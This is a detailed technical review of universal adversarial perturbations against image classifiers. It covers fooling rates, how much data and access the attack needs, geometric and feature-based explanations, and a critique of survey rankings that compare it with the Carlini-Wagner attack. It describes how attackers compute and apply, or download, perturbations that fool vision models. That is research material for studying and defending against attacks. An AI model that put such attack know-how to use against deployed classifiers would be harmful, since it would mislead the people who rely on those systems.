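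Sometimes no v fools both images. If B's direction were (−1, 0), the opposite of A's, v would need a first value of at least 1 to fool A and at most −1 to fool B. The algorithm would alternate between (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the fooling rate would stay at 50%. A universal perturbation for thousands of images can exist only if many of them have directions that roughly agree, which depends on the geometry of the model's decision boundaries.

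### Fooling rates on ImageNet

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed their perturbations from 10,000 ImageNet training images, an average of 10 per class. They measured the fooling rate on the 50,000 validation images, which the algorithm had not used. On the 0-to-255 pixel scale, the limits on the size of a perturbation were 2,000 in L2 norm and 10 in L-infinity norm. An average validation image has norms of about 50,000 and 250, so each limit is about 4% of the image's corresponding norm. The perturbations were hard to see in the examples they published.

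| Network | L2, images used | L2, new images | L-infinity, images used | L-infinity, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.4% | 85.6% | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 85.9% | 87.0% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.7% | 90.3% | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 86.9% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.9% | 82.0% | 80.8% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 89.7% | 88.5% | 85.4% | 84.0% |

The fooling rates on new images range from 77.8% to 93.7%, each at most 2.4 percentage points below the rate on the images used to compute v, so the perturbations hardly overfit. For comparison, random changes with an L2 length of 2,000 fooled CaffeNet on only 10% of the validation images.

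The networks rank differently under the two norms. VGG-16 was the easiest to fool in L2 and the second hardest in L-infinity. However, the two limits are not equivalent. A 224-by-224 colour image has 150,528 values, and changing each of them by 10 gives an L2 length of about 3,880, nearly twice the L2 limit. The L2 limit does allow a few values to change by far more than 10. Higher fooling rates may be possible within either limit, because the algorithm stops once it reaches its target.

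Universal perturbations fool CaffeNet and VGG-F on more than nine in ten validation images. This rate is an average over images, and on CaffeNet about 3,350 of the 50,000 kept their labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues misleadingly write that, for any natural image in the validation set, the perturbation fools these models more than nine times out of ten. A fixed perturbation v either changes the label of a given image or doesn't, and repeating the test gives the same result.

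A universal perturbation has to be much larger than a perturbation computed for a single image. In the DeepFool experiments, the average per-image perturbation was 0.27% of the image's L2 norm on CaffeNet and 0.19% on GoogLeNet. A universal perturbation of 4% is roughly 15 and 21 times as large, and it still fails on some images. In the L-infinity norm, Shafahi and colleagues note that per-image perturbations of 2 are often enough to considerably reduce the accuracy of an ordinarily trained ImageNet classifier, while earlier work on universal perturbations used 10. Universal perturbations are therefore weak attacks for their size, but they are useful to an attacker because a single one works on so many images.

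### How many sample images it takes

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in the conference version of *Universal adversarial perturbations*, also computed perturbations for GoogLeNet from 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 images. The perturbation computed from 500 images fooled the model on more than 30% of the validation set, even though at least half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes had no image in that sample.

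That is far below the 78.9% they got with 10,000 images. In *Fast Feature Fool*, Mopuri, Garg and Babu (2017) describe the fooling rate as "directly proportional" to the amount of data. This overstates the relationship, since 20 times as many images raised the rate by a factor of at most 2.6. They also argue that the attack is impractical because an attacker is unlikely to have the model's training data. But the algorithm only needs similar images, and it uses the labels the model gives them rather than their correct labels.

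A small replication, Radji's *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), computed the perturbation from validation images instead. It attacked VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, on a dataset with 20 classes. With 1,000 images and an L2 limit of 2,000, the fooling rate reached only 56%, short of the 80% target. It was about 40% on the whole validation set, which included those 1,000 images.

Radji attributes the missed target to having too few images. That could explain the drop from 56% to 40%, but probably not why the rate reached only 56% in the first place, if he measured it on the 1,000 images, as the stopping rule implies. The target should normally be easier to reach on a smaller set, because v has to work on fewer images. The different network, dataset or code seems a more likely cause.

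Later methods need fewer images, which suggests that the original algorithm uses its data inefficiently:

- *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) reports a fooling rate above 60% on GoogLeNet with 500 images, about twice the original algorithm's rate. However, that attack also distorts the image spatially, so it isn't limited to adding a fixed v.
- Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, credit another method with more than 60% from just 64 images, although their own table gives it 52% on VGG-16 and 60% on VGG-19.
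- In *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023), the number of images made little difference on ResNet-50, and 100 were enough for high fooling rates.

The amount of data can still matter for newer methods. Shafahi and colleagues replaced DeepFool with ordinary gradient steps on the training loss, and their attack on Inception v3 improved significantly once they used more images than there were classes.

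### What the fooling rate counts

The original attack is untargeted, meaning that its algorithm has no way to choose the new label. Even a change from one breed of dog to another counts as a success. Zhang and colleagues define a separate measure for targeted universal perturbations, the targeted fooling ratio, which is the share of images that receive one chosen label.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that most perturbed images were given one of a few labels, although nothing in the algorithm favors those labels. They published 12 perturbed photographs for GoogLeNet, four of them taken with a phone. The network labeled two of the 12 as Indian elephants, two as African grey parrots and two as macaws.

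The fooling rate also differs from an error rate, because it counts changes to labels that were already wrong. In the DeepFool experiments, CaffeNet had a test error of 42.6% on ImageNet, so it labeled 57.4% of the unmodified images correctly. If the CaffeNet model in the later experiment had the same test error, its accuracy could fall by at most 57.4 points, even with a fooling rate of 93.3%. The perturbation left 6.7% of labels unchanged, so at least 50.7% of all images must have gone from a right label to a wrong one. The remaining changes replaced a wrong label with another wrong one or, occasionally, with the right one.

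For this reason, Shafahi and colleagues preferred to measure accuracy. They ran the original authors' code with 5,000 images, 10 passes and an L-infinity limit of 10. Validation accuracy fell from 70.9% to 36.0% on VGG-16 and from 69.7% to 40.7% on Inception v1 (GoogLeNet).

These results look weaker than the original ones. Unless the perturbation corrected many wrong labels, around 40% of the images kept a correct label on Inception v1, so the fooling rate was at most about 60%, compared with 78.9% in the original experiment. The smaller sample, half as many images, and the cap of 10 passes may each explain part of the difference. The original rates therefore show what the algorithm can achieve under favourable settings, and rates are likely to be lower with less data or time.

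### Access needed to compute it and to apply it

The original algorithm for computing v requires white-box access because DeepFool needs the gradients of the class scores at every step, in principle one for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The attacker also needs sample images and a fair amount of computing time, since the algorithm handles one image at a time. DeepFool took about 0.8 seconds per image on GoogLeNet with a consumer graphics card, so a pass over 10,000 images would take more than two hours if every image needed a step. When Shafahi and colleagues reran the algorithm, the whole computation took about 1 hour 41 minutes for VGG-16 and 2 hours 44 minutes for Inception v1.

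Applying v takes one addition per pixel value and requires no gradients, sample images or output from the model, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack needs the model's gradients again for every new image. Spread over the 50,000 validation images, the 2 hours 44 minutes for Inception v1 come to about 0.2 seconds per image, and the average falls as the attacker uses v on more images. Shafahi and colleagues point out that universal perturbations suit an attacker who can't compute a new change on the spot, or who doesn't yet know which object the model will be shown.

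One person can also compute v and another apply it. The GitHub code page for *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) offers ready-made perturbations for pre-trained ImageNet models, so anyone can download one and add it to a photograph without running the model.

The attacker still needs some access to the input, because the ImageNet tests add the perturbation to the digital image before it reaches the network. Someone who can only place an object in front of a camera cannot do this directly. A little of the perturbation can also be lost, because the published algorithm doesn't keep pixels in the valid range. In an ordinary image file, where values stop at 255, adding 10 to a pixel at 250 raises it by only 5. Rounding matters less than it does for the Carlini-Wagner attack, because it shifts each value by at most 0.5, while the L-infinity perturbations can change a value by up to 10.

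A downloaded perturbation is also tied to the network it came from, and it usually fools other networks less often.

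## Why one perturbation can fool a model on most images

In a 2016 paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared several perturbations on CaffeNet to find out why the directions that fool individual images agree well enough for a single perturbation to work. They scaled all the perturbations to an L2 norm of 2,000. The universal perturbation fooled the network on 85% of validation images, while a random vector fooled it on 10%. A perturbation computed for one randomly chosen image and the sum of the perturbations for all the sample images also did much worse than the universal one.

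### Why a random direction has to be so long

The shortest path from an image to the nearest decision boundary meets the boundary at right angles, in a direction called the normal. If the boundary is flat, only the part of a perturbation that points along the normal brings the image closer to it. A random vector of length L in d dimensions has a component of about L/√d along any given direction. A random perturbation must therefore have a length of about √d · r to cross a boundary at distance r.

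Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, measured an average DeepFool perturbation of about 64 on AlexNet, which is nearly the same network as CaffeNet. An AlexNet input has 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 values, and the square root of that is about 393. A random vector would therefore need a length of about 64 × 393, or 25,000, which is roughly in line with the 20,000 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give for most images. A random vector of length 2,000 has a component of only about 5 along the normal to the decision boundary.

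The universal perturbation works at a tenth of the length that a random direction needs, so the normals for different images can't be unrelated.

### The matrix of normals

To measure how closely the normals align, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found the smallest perturbation they could for each of many validation images, scaled it to length 1 and made it a column of a matrix. The singular values of this matrix measure how the columns spread over different directions. With 100 columns, the largest singular value would be 10 and the other 99 would be zero if all the normals pointed the same way, while all 100 would be 1 if the normals were all at right angles to each other.

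On CaffeNet, the singular values of the matrix of normals fell much faster than those of a matrix with random columns. Most normals therefore lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the images have.

The next test used a random vector of length 2,000 from the space spanned by the first 100 singular vectors, which are the directions that capture most of the normals. It fooled CaffeNet on about 38% of a separate set of images. Such a vector has a component of about 2,000/√100 = 200 along a normal in the space, well above the average distance of 64 to the nearest boundary. But it points away from the nearest boundary as often as towards it, so with flat boundaries it would push at most half of the images across, on average. If every image were 64 from its boundary and every normal lay entirely in the space, the expected rate would be about 37%. The close match is partly luck,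 since neither assumption holds exactly, but flat boundaries seem to be enough to explain this result.

The 85% is harder to explain. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the gap to their algorithm, which chooses a direction that fools the model on many images instead of picking one at random from the space.

### What flat boundaries can explain

A year later, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, turned the argument into a theorem. They later renamed the paper *Robustness of Classifiers to Universal Perturbations: A Geometric Perspective*. The theorem sets every image's distance to the boundary to 1 and makes two assumptions:

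- Near each image, the label changes if v or its opposite, −v, reaches the flat boundary.
- For almost all images, at least a share s of the normal's length lies in one space of m dimensions.

Then there is a v with

‖v‖₂ ≤ √(e·m) / (δ·s)

such that adding or subtracting v changes the label of at least 1 − δ of the images. Here e is about 2.718.

The proof draws v at random from the space. For any one image, v has a large enough component along the normal with probability at least 1 − δ. On average, a random v therefore fools the model on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the images, so at least one v must fool it on at least that fraction.

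The theorem lets the attacker add v to some images and subtract it from others, but a universal perturbation has to be added to every image. If two balanced classes lie on opposite sides of one flat boundary, adding a single v can push only one of them across.

The bound is also loose for deep networks. A linear classifier with ten classes has normals in at most nine dimensions, so with δ = 0.2 and s = 1 the bound is about 25 times the distance to the boundary. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note that the normals of deep networks typically need more dimensions than there are classes. With m = 1,000 dimensions, the bound is 261 times the distance, which is a length of about 17,000 on AlexNet. This isn't much below the length a random direction needs and is more than eight times the length of the universal perturbations that work. The theorem allows for these shorter perturbations because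 it only gives an upper bound, but it doesn't predict them.

### What curvature adds

A boundary has positive curvature in some direction if it bends around the image in that direction. A step at right angles to the normal never reaches a flat boundary, but it can reach one that bends around the image. If the boundary is a circle with a radius of 10 times the image's distance from it, a sideways step of √(2 × 10 − 1), or about 4.4, times that distance reaches it. With a radius of 100 times the distance, the step has to be about 14 times the distance. A step of the same size in the opposite direction also reaches the boundary, so the attacker no longer has to choose between adding and subtracting the perturbation.

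The curved-boundary theorem again sets the distance to 1. It assumes that there is a space of m dimensions in which most directions have positive curvature for almost every image. More precisely, take a random direction in that space and look at the boundary in the plane that contains this direction and the normal. With probability at least 1 − β, the boundary must lie inside a disc, whose radius shrinks as the curvature γ (gamma) grows. This has to hold as far out as the length of v. Then some v with

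‖v‖₂ ≤ (1/γ) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / m) + 1/√γ

changes the label of at least 1 − δ − β of the images. With m = 100 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 5.6 times the distance for γ = 0.1, and about 34 times for γ = 0.01. The normals don't have to agree at all. The proof again uses random vectors, so it also suggests a way to make universal perturbations: find the curved space and draw from it.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried this on LeNet, a small network they trained on CIFAR-10. For each of 100 training images, they computed the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the boundary bends, at the nearest boundary point. They averaged these matrices and kept the directions with the largest positive curvature. On 1,000 validation images, the boundary was also positively curved on average in the space spanned by these directions, as long as the space had few dimensions.

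Random vectors from the curved space fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of validation images, though they were only a fifth as long as random noise must be to fool it on most images. The original algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the space of normals could not reach such high rates. This comparison is the best evidence that curvature matters as well as agreement between normals.

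However, the LeNet test covers only one small network, and it measured average curvature, which is a weaker condition than the one in the theorem. For CaffeNet, the evidence is a set of cross-sections in which the boundary bends strongly around the image in the direction of a universal perturbation and is nearly flat in random directions. The theorem shows that shared positive curvature is sufficient for small universal perturbations, but not that it is necessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that curvature is "the governing factor".

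In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) say that their method corrects errors in earlier curvature estimates. On CIFAR-10 networks, they found both positive and negative curvature at every boundary point they examined. In ordinarily trained networks, the mean curvature tended to be negative, even within the space of directions in which the boundary was closest. These results suggest that a small change to an individual image can fool the model even in a direction where the boundary isn't positively curved. They don't refute the theorem, because it needs only a small space of positively curved directions, and because Paiton and colleagues computed their spaces separately for each image.

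### Disturbing an early layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, construct universal perturbations without using decision boundaries. They look for a v that changes the output of one hidden layer as much as possible. For a small v, the change in the layer's output f(x) is approximately

f(x + v) − f(x) ≈ J(x)·v

where J(x) is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how each output of the layer responds to each pixel value. They stack the Jacobians of a batch of images and find the v that makes the combined change largest within an L-infinity limit. This v is a singular vector of the stacked matrix, in a generalised sense that allows one norm for the perturbation and another for the layer's output.

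The power method finds the perturbation v by repeatedly multiplying it by the matrix and then by the matrix's transpose, adjusting the result for the chosen norms after each multiplication. With an L-infinity limit of 10, the last adjustment keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel value goes up or down by the full 10. For 64 images and an early layer of VGG-19, the matrix would take up about 30 terabytes, but the method needs only the products, so it never has to store the matrix.

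With 64 images, the best fooling rates on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images were 52% on VGG-16, 60% on VGG-19 and 44% on ResNet-50. Using a different norm for the layer's output raised the VGG-19 rate to about 63%, which is probably why others credit the method with more than 60%. With only 16 images, the method still reached 56%. In the same comparison, the original algorithm reached only about 20% with 128 images. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) extends the approach to sparse perturbations.

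The method works, but its explanation doesn't fully fit the results. If disturbing a layer were all that mattered, layers that a perturbation can disturb more should give higher fooling rates. On VGG-16, a layer with a singular value of 6,283 gave a fooling rate of 50%, while one with a value of 1,166 gave 52%. Khrulkov and Oseledets see a rough match when comparing networks, with larger singular values for VGG-19 than for VGG-16, but their tables show the larger value for VGG-16 at all four layers.

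They also noticed that layers near the input gave the best perturbations, which looked like patterns of edges. They suggest that such patterns ruin the network's detection of real edges, which would make them effective on almost any image.

### The perturbation as a feature

A universal perturbation causes many images to end up with the same few labels. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph with an arrow from each original label to the label that most of its images received after the perturbation. The graph split into separate groups, and within each group most arrows led to a single dominant label. They guessed that this happens because the dominant labels occupy large regions of the space of images.

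In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) argue instead that a universal perturbation contains strong features of some class, and that the image behaves like noise added to those features.

To test this, they gave VGG-19 an image, a perturbation and the sum of the two as separate inputs, and compared the 1,000 logits for each. If the logits for the sum correlate highly with those for one of its parts, that part dominates. They first checked the method on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 pairs, the model gave the sum the same label as one of the photographs, and in 96% of these, that photograph's logits had the higher correlation with the sum's.

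When a universal perturbation aimed at the label "sea lion" was added to an image, the logits for the perturbed image correlated more strongly with those for the perturbation alone than with those for the original image. The correlation with the original image was close to zero, whereas it was 0.91 when moderate random noise was added instead. Untargeted universal perturbations also had more influence on the logits than the image did, but by a smaller margin. The main experiments used a single photograph, and a supplement gives further examples.

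When a perturbation was made for one image, the logits for the perturbation alone correlated only weakly with those for the perturbed image. The logits for the original image correlated more strongly, even though the perturbation had changed the label. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such perturbations form the features of the new class only in combination with their image. The feature explanation therefore applies to universal perturbations but not to the per-image perturbations that a Carlini-Wagner attack produces.

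If the images are only background noise, an attacker should be able to compute the perturbation from unrelated photographs. Perturbations computed from ImageNet images made GoogLeNet assign the chosen label to 59.9% of test images, averaged over eight target labels. Perturbations computed from three other photograph collections succeeded on 59.8%, 58.9% and 60.0%. This fits the feature explanation, but it also fits the geometric one if the boundaries near other photographs have similar normals or curvature. White images and random noise gave worse results than photographs, so the perturbation probably depends on some general properties of photographs.

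Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, found further support by measuring the entropy of each layer's activity, which is low when a few neurons dominate. In deep layers, images with a targeted universal perturbation had much lower entropy than clean images, close to that of the perturbation alone. Early layers showed little difference.

### Where the explanations meet

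Jetley and colleagues connect curvature with features. For each class, they found the directions in which, on average over many images, the boundary between that class and the others curves most. Moving almost any image far enough along a positively curved direction, forward or backward, made the model assign it to that class. For example, the model labeled a deer a "frog" when the image had faint diamond-shaped stripes added. Moving along a negatively curved direction took images out of the class, and moving along a flat direction had almost no effect.

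They then kept only the images' components in the most curved directions. In many cases, a few of these directions were enough to preserve most of the network's accuracy. DeepFool, fast-gradient-sign and universal perturbations also lay largely in these directions. The singular vectors of a matrix of DeepFool perturbations, which is much like the matrix of normals, gave similar results. Jetley and colleagues conclude that the network is vulnerable in the same directions it uses to recognise ordinary images.

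This would explain why normals, curvature and features all seem to work as explanations, because they could be different ways of measuring the same few directions. But a universal perturbation seems to use only part of what the network has learned. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) assigned random new labels to images from ten classes and added perturbations aimed at those labels. They trained new networks on the relabelled images and tested them on unmodified ones. With per-image perturbations, the new networks reached 74.5% accuracy, so the perturbations must have contained features that help to recognise real objects. With universal perturbations, they reached only 23.2%.

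The accuracy generally fell as each perturbation had to work on more images, from 57.4% with 8 images to 19.1% with 256. Yet the universal perturbations looked more like their target classes to a person, with patterns resembling birds and the heads of dogs and cats. They also kept some of their effect when Park and colleagues shifted them across the image, while per-image perturbations fell to chance after a shift of more than eight pixels. Apparently, a pattern can be recognisable and work on many images while carrying little of the information a network needs to classify real images.

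### Where they lead to different predictions

Subtracting a universal perturbation instead of adding it would help separate the explanations. If positive curvature is the cause, subtraction should work about as well. If the cause is a sea-lion pattern, its negative shouldn't look like a sea lion to the network, so the perturbed images should at least stop being classified as sea lions. The results of Jetley and colleagues favour curvature, but they chose their directions for being curved, so the same test on perturbations from the original algorithm or from Zhang and colleagues would be more informative.

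If a universal perturbation works by adding a dominant feature, the network should be confident in the new label. The low entropy that Sun and colleagues measured fits this explanation, but the perturbations of Khrulkov and Oseledets usually left the network unsure. On ResNet-50, for example, a photograph labelled "mashed potato" with 94.2% probability became a "stole" with only 21.7%. Some universal perturbations probably work by adding a strong feature and others by damaging the features already in the image.

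The explanations also differ on how much accuracy a network would lose by becoming resistant. Jetley and colleagues argue that suppressing the vulnerable directions must reduce accuracy, because the network needs them to classify ordinary images. Sun and colleagues retrained seven networks to classify images correctly even when a few neurons dominated a layer. This reduced the average success rate of targeted universal perturbations from 79.4% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell by about two percentage points. If the retrained networks also withstand perturbations designed specifically against them, the features behind targeted universal perturbations can't be very important for ordinary classification.

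## How surveys came to rank the two methods first

The two methods' joint first place comes from a survey that Akhtar and Mian wrote in 2018 for readers beyond computer vision. One of its tables rates the strength of twelve attacks with two to five asterisks, and these two received five. In their 2016 papers, neither Carlini and Wagner nor Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who introduced universal perturbations, tested the other group's method.

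### The 2018 table

| Attack | Access | Aim | Works on | Norm | Asterisks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | White-box | Targeted | One image | L0, L2, L-infinity | 5 |
| Universal perturbations | White-box | Untargeted | Most images | L2, L-infinity | 5 |
| Iterated gradient sign (two versions) | White-box | Untargeted | One image | L-infinity | 4 |
| DeepFool | White-box | Untargeted | One image | L2, L-infinity | 4 |
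| UPSET | Black-box | Targeted | Most images | L-infinity | 4 |
| ANGRI | Black-box | Targeted | One image | L-infinity | 4 |
| Houdini | Black-box | Targeted | One image | L2, L-infinity | 4 |
| Adversarial transformation networks | White-box | Targeted | One image | L-infinity | 4 |
| L-BFGS | White-box | Targeted | One image | L-infinity | 3 |
| Fast gradient sign | White-box | Targeted | One image | L-infinity | 3 |
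| Saliency map | White-box | Targeted | One image | L0 | 3 |
| One-pixel | Black-box | Untargeted | One image | L0 | 2 |

UPSET trains a network to produce one fixed perturbation for each target label, and ANGRI is its image-specific counterpart. Houdini handles measures of error that have no convenient gradient, such as the word-error rate in speech recognition. Adversarial transformation networks turn images directly into adversarial examples. The one-pixel attack uses an evolutionary search to find a single pixel to change.

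The February 2018 PDF of Akhtar and Mian's survey gives Carlini-Wagner attacks and universal adversarial perturbations five asterisks each. A machine-generated text version shows only four for each, which would create an eight-way tie.

According to the caption, the marks are based on "the impression from the reviewed literature". Akhtar and Mian don't explain individual marks, but their descriptions suggest that the two top-ranked methods received high marks for different reasons. They report that the Carlini-Wagner attack almost completely defeats defensive distillation, and that examples made on ordinary networks also fool distilled ones, but they don't give a success rate or the size of the changes. For universal perturbations, they report fooling rates of around 80% or more with changes no larger than 4% of the image norm, and some success across different networks.

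Apart from their rank, the two leading methods have little in common in the table. Both need white-box access and work in L2 and L-infinity, but the Carlini-Wagner attack seeks a chosen label for one image, while a universal perturbation seeks any new label for most images. The norm column lists the norm that each attack restricts, but it doesn't show that the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises that norm, while the universal algorithm only keeps it under a limit.

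The columns don't explain the number of asterisks either. UPSET's perturbations are universal, targeted and black-box, which seems harder to achieve than the original universal attack, yet UPSET has one fewer asterisk. Akhtar and Mian mention UPSET results only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so the lack of ImageNet results may have counted against it.

The one-pixel attack's last place also depends on the measure. Akhtar and Mian report that the attack fooled three networks on 70.97% of the test images by changing one pixel per image. The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack changed 5.9 pixels on average on CIFAR-10, even for the easiest targets. These figures don't show that the one-pixel attack is better, because the networks differed and it failed on 29% of its images. But judged by the number of pixels changed, it isn't obviously the weakest of the twelve.

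Some of the descriptive entries are wrong by the survey's own account:

- The table places L-BFGS under L-infinity, but the survey's formula for it minimises the L2 norm.
- It calls fast gradient sign targeted, but the standard version moves away from the correct label without choosing a new one.
- It calls both versions of iterated gradient sign untargeted, although one of them aims for the least likely label.

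Readers can check these entries against the text, but they have no way to check the asterisks.

### Putting both methods on one scale

If the asterisks measured one quantity, the two methods should be similar on some common measure. Perturbation size is the easiest to test. Dividing the limits on universal perturbations (2,000 in L2 and 10 in L-infinity) by 255 converts them to the 0-to-1 pixel scale that Carlini and Wagner used.

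| Norm | Universal limit | Carlini-Wagner mean, untargeted, ImageNet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 7.8 | 0.32 | about 25 |
| L-infinity | 0.039 | 0.004 | about 10 |

Even when the Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack had to produce the least likely label, its mean change was 0.01, about a quarter of the limit for universal perturbations.

The experiments differ in several ways, including image size. Inception v3, which Carlini and Wagner attacked, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, while many of the networks in the universal experiments take 224 by 224. The same L2 length spread over more values changes each value less. Adjusting for image size widens the L2 gap to a factor of about 33, because the root-mean-square change per value is about 5.2 steps on the 256-step scale for the universal limit and 0.16 for the Carlini-Wagner mean.

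The choice of network also matters, and DeepFool results show roughly how much. The universal L2 limit is about 8.6 times the mean DeepFool change that Carlini and Wagner measured on Inception v3, compared with about 15 times on CaffeNet and 21 times on GoogLeNet. Changing the network and the test set-up can therefore shift the ratio by a factor of two or more, but not by a factor of 25.

Finally, the table compares a limit for the universal perturbations with a mean for the Carlini-Wagner attack, and only the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on every image. If 5% of the Carlini-Wagner images had needed an L2 change above the universal limit of 7.8, those images alone would have raised the mean to at least 0.39, but the reported mean is 0.32. The Carlini-Wagner attack therefore succeeded within the universal limit on at least 95% of the images, compared with 82.0% to 90.3% for the universal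 perturbations.

The same reasoning gives a lower bound of only about 88% in L-infinity, which is below the best universal result of 93.7%. This bound assumes the worst case, in which every image above the limit is only just above it and all the others need almost no change, so the true share is probably much higher.

Even an experiment that runs both attacks may not show which is stronger. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label" (2020)* used an L-infinity limit of 10 for its attacks, but ran the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool without it because they don't enforce such a limit. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations and Image Spam Classifiers* (2021), both methods pushed four spam-image classifiers close to an AUC of 0.5, the score for random guessing, so AUC can hardly separate them.

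### Why a universal perturbation can't win at equal access

By definition, an ideal per-image attack does at least as well as any universal perturbation, given the same budget and full access to the same model, so the gap in size isn't an accident of these experiments.

Suppose a universal perturbation v of size at most ξ fools a model on 850 out of 1,000 images. For each of those 850 images, v is itself a change within the budget that alters the label. An ideal per-image attack finds such a change whenever one exists, so it also fools the model on all 850. It may fool the model on some of the other 150 as well, because it can use a different change for each. In symbols, for every image x,

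if k(x + v) ≠ k(x) and ‖v‖ ≤ ξ, then some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ξ gives k(x + δ) ≠ k(x)

because δ = v is one such change. Here k(x) is the label the model gives to x. Averaging over all images shows that the best possible per-image fooling rate is at least as high as the fooling rate of v.

A universal perturbation can't always match a per-image attack, because it applies the same change to every image. If two images need opposite changes, it can fool the model on only one of them, while a per-image attack can fool it on both.

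The argument also covers targeted attacks, because if v gives an image a chosen label, v is a candidate for a per-image attack targeting that label. The result still holds with pixel limits, as long as they apply to both attacks. If adding v pushes a pixel above 1 or below 0, clipping the pixel makes its change smaller, so it stays within the budget.

However, the Carlini-Wagner attack isn't an ideal per-image attack, because it can miss a change that v would have provided. An attacker who already has v can remove this risk by also trying v on each image, which takes one extra pass through the network. The combined attack fools at least as many images as v does.

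The argument doesn't cover how much computation an attack takes, or an attacker who loses access to the model after computing v, and a universal perturbation has an advantage in both respects. The five asterisks for universal perturbations make sense as a rating of how widely they apply or how convenient they are, but they can't justify ranking them above, or even generally level with, the best per-image attacks for success within a perturbation budget when the attacker has full access to the model.

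### A survey with stated criteria

Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, rated 28 attacks with one to three asterisks and explained what counts towards the score. Their strength mark has four ingredients:

- The size of the change and the fooling rate count for one to three.
- A targeted attack gets three and an untargeted one gets one.
- An attack that can find universal perturbations gets three, while an image-specific one gets one or two, depending on the size of its changes.
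- An attack with successful tests against a wide range of defences gets two or three, and other attacks get one.

The final score is the average. Both methods have three asterisks for strength, but so do nine others, including L-BFGS and PGD. Both also have three for the thoroughness of their experiments. For complexity and for research impact, the Carlini-Wagner attack has three and universal perturbations have two. Research impact is based on citations per month, which Serban and colleagues say isn't a direct measure of quality.

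Their table doesn't show the marks for each ingredient, but the rules set a ceiling for each attack:

| Ingredient | Carlini-Wagner | Universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Size of change and fooling rate | up to 3 | up to 3 |
| Targeted or untargeted | 3 | 1 |
| Universal or image-specific | up to 2 | 3 |
| Tests against defences | up to 3 | up to 3 |
| Highest possible average | 2.75 | 2.5 |

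The Carlini-Wagner attack scores higher for being targeted and slightly lower for working on one image at a time. Universal perturbations score higher for working across many images but lower for being untargeted. To reach three asterisks, they need full marks for both size and defences, and the resulting average of 2.5 must be rounded up. With the lowest mark for defences, their average would be at most 2.0. A universal perturbation for ImageNet is also large compared with per-image changes, so full marks for size would have to be based mainly on its fooling rate.

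Other entries show that a plain average can't have produced the whole table. Serban and colleagues list PGD as untargeted, and it is image-specific, so its average can't exceed 2.25, yet they give it three asterisks. They list Khrulkov and Oseledets's singular-vector attack as targeted, and it is universal, so its average can't be below 2, yet they give it one asterisk. They must have weighted the ingredients unequally or adjusted some marks by judgement.

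The two surveys also disagree on older attacks. Akhtar and Mian gave DeepFool four asterisks out of five and L-BFGS three. Serban and colleagues gave DeepFool one out of three and L-BFGS three. Their preference for targeted attacks probably explains much of the difference, because DeepFool can't choose a label. Their 2020 ranking is misleading for someone who wants the smallest untargeted change, since Carlini and Wagner report that DeepFool finds adversarial examples closer to the original input than L-BFGS does.

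Stating the criteria is still a clear improvement over the 2018 asterisks, because a reader who doesn't care about targeting can ignore that criterion and see roughly which attacks would change rank.

### How the claim travelled

Akhtar, Mian and colleagues write in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), their sequel to the first survey, that later reviews often follow the first one closely. They also count more than 3,000 new papers on adversarial attacks and defences since the first survey appeared.

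The sequel describes the two methods again in its section on first-generation attacks, but doesn't rate them with asterisks. Akhtar and colleagues write that researchers generally consider the Carlini-Wagner attack very strong, but that it requires a lot of computation. They make no comparable claim about the strength of universal perturbations, and note that people can often slightly perceive a change of 4% of the image norm. They say PGD is widely regarded as one of the most powerful attacks. In 2018, the very similar iterated gradient sign method had one asterisk fewer than the two top-rated methods.

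The meaning of "fooling rate" shifted as well. The sequel's glossary defines it as the share of adversarial images that the model labels incorrectly, but its formula for universal perturbations still counts changed labels. Readers therefore can't safely compare fooling rates from different papers without checking how each paper defines the term.

Other texts mostly repeat the claim of superior strength for the Carlini-Wagner attack alone, and they differ in whether they date it:

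- *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) calls the attacks superior to the state of the art "at the time", and names the rivals and datasets. It also describes their lead as consistent, which overlooks the L-infinity result on the easiest CIFAR-10 targets.
- Vakanski (2024), in *Evasion Attacks against White-box Machine Learning Models*, a university lecture, calls them the strongest attacks "At the time of publishing". The University of Idaho's *Lecture 6 Evasion Attacks against ML Models* (2020) already had the same sentence.
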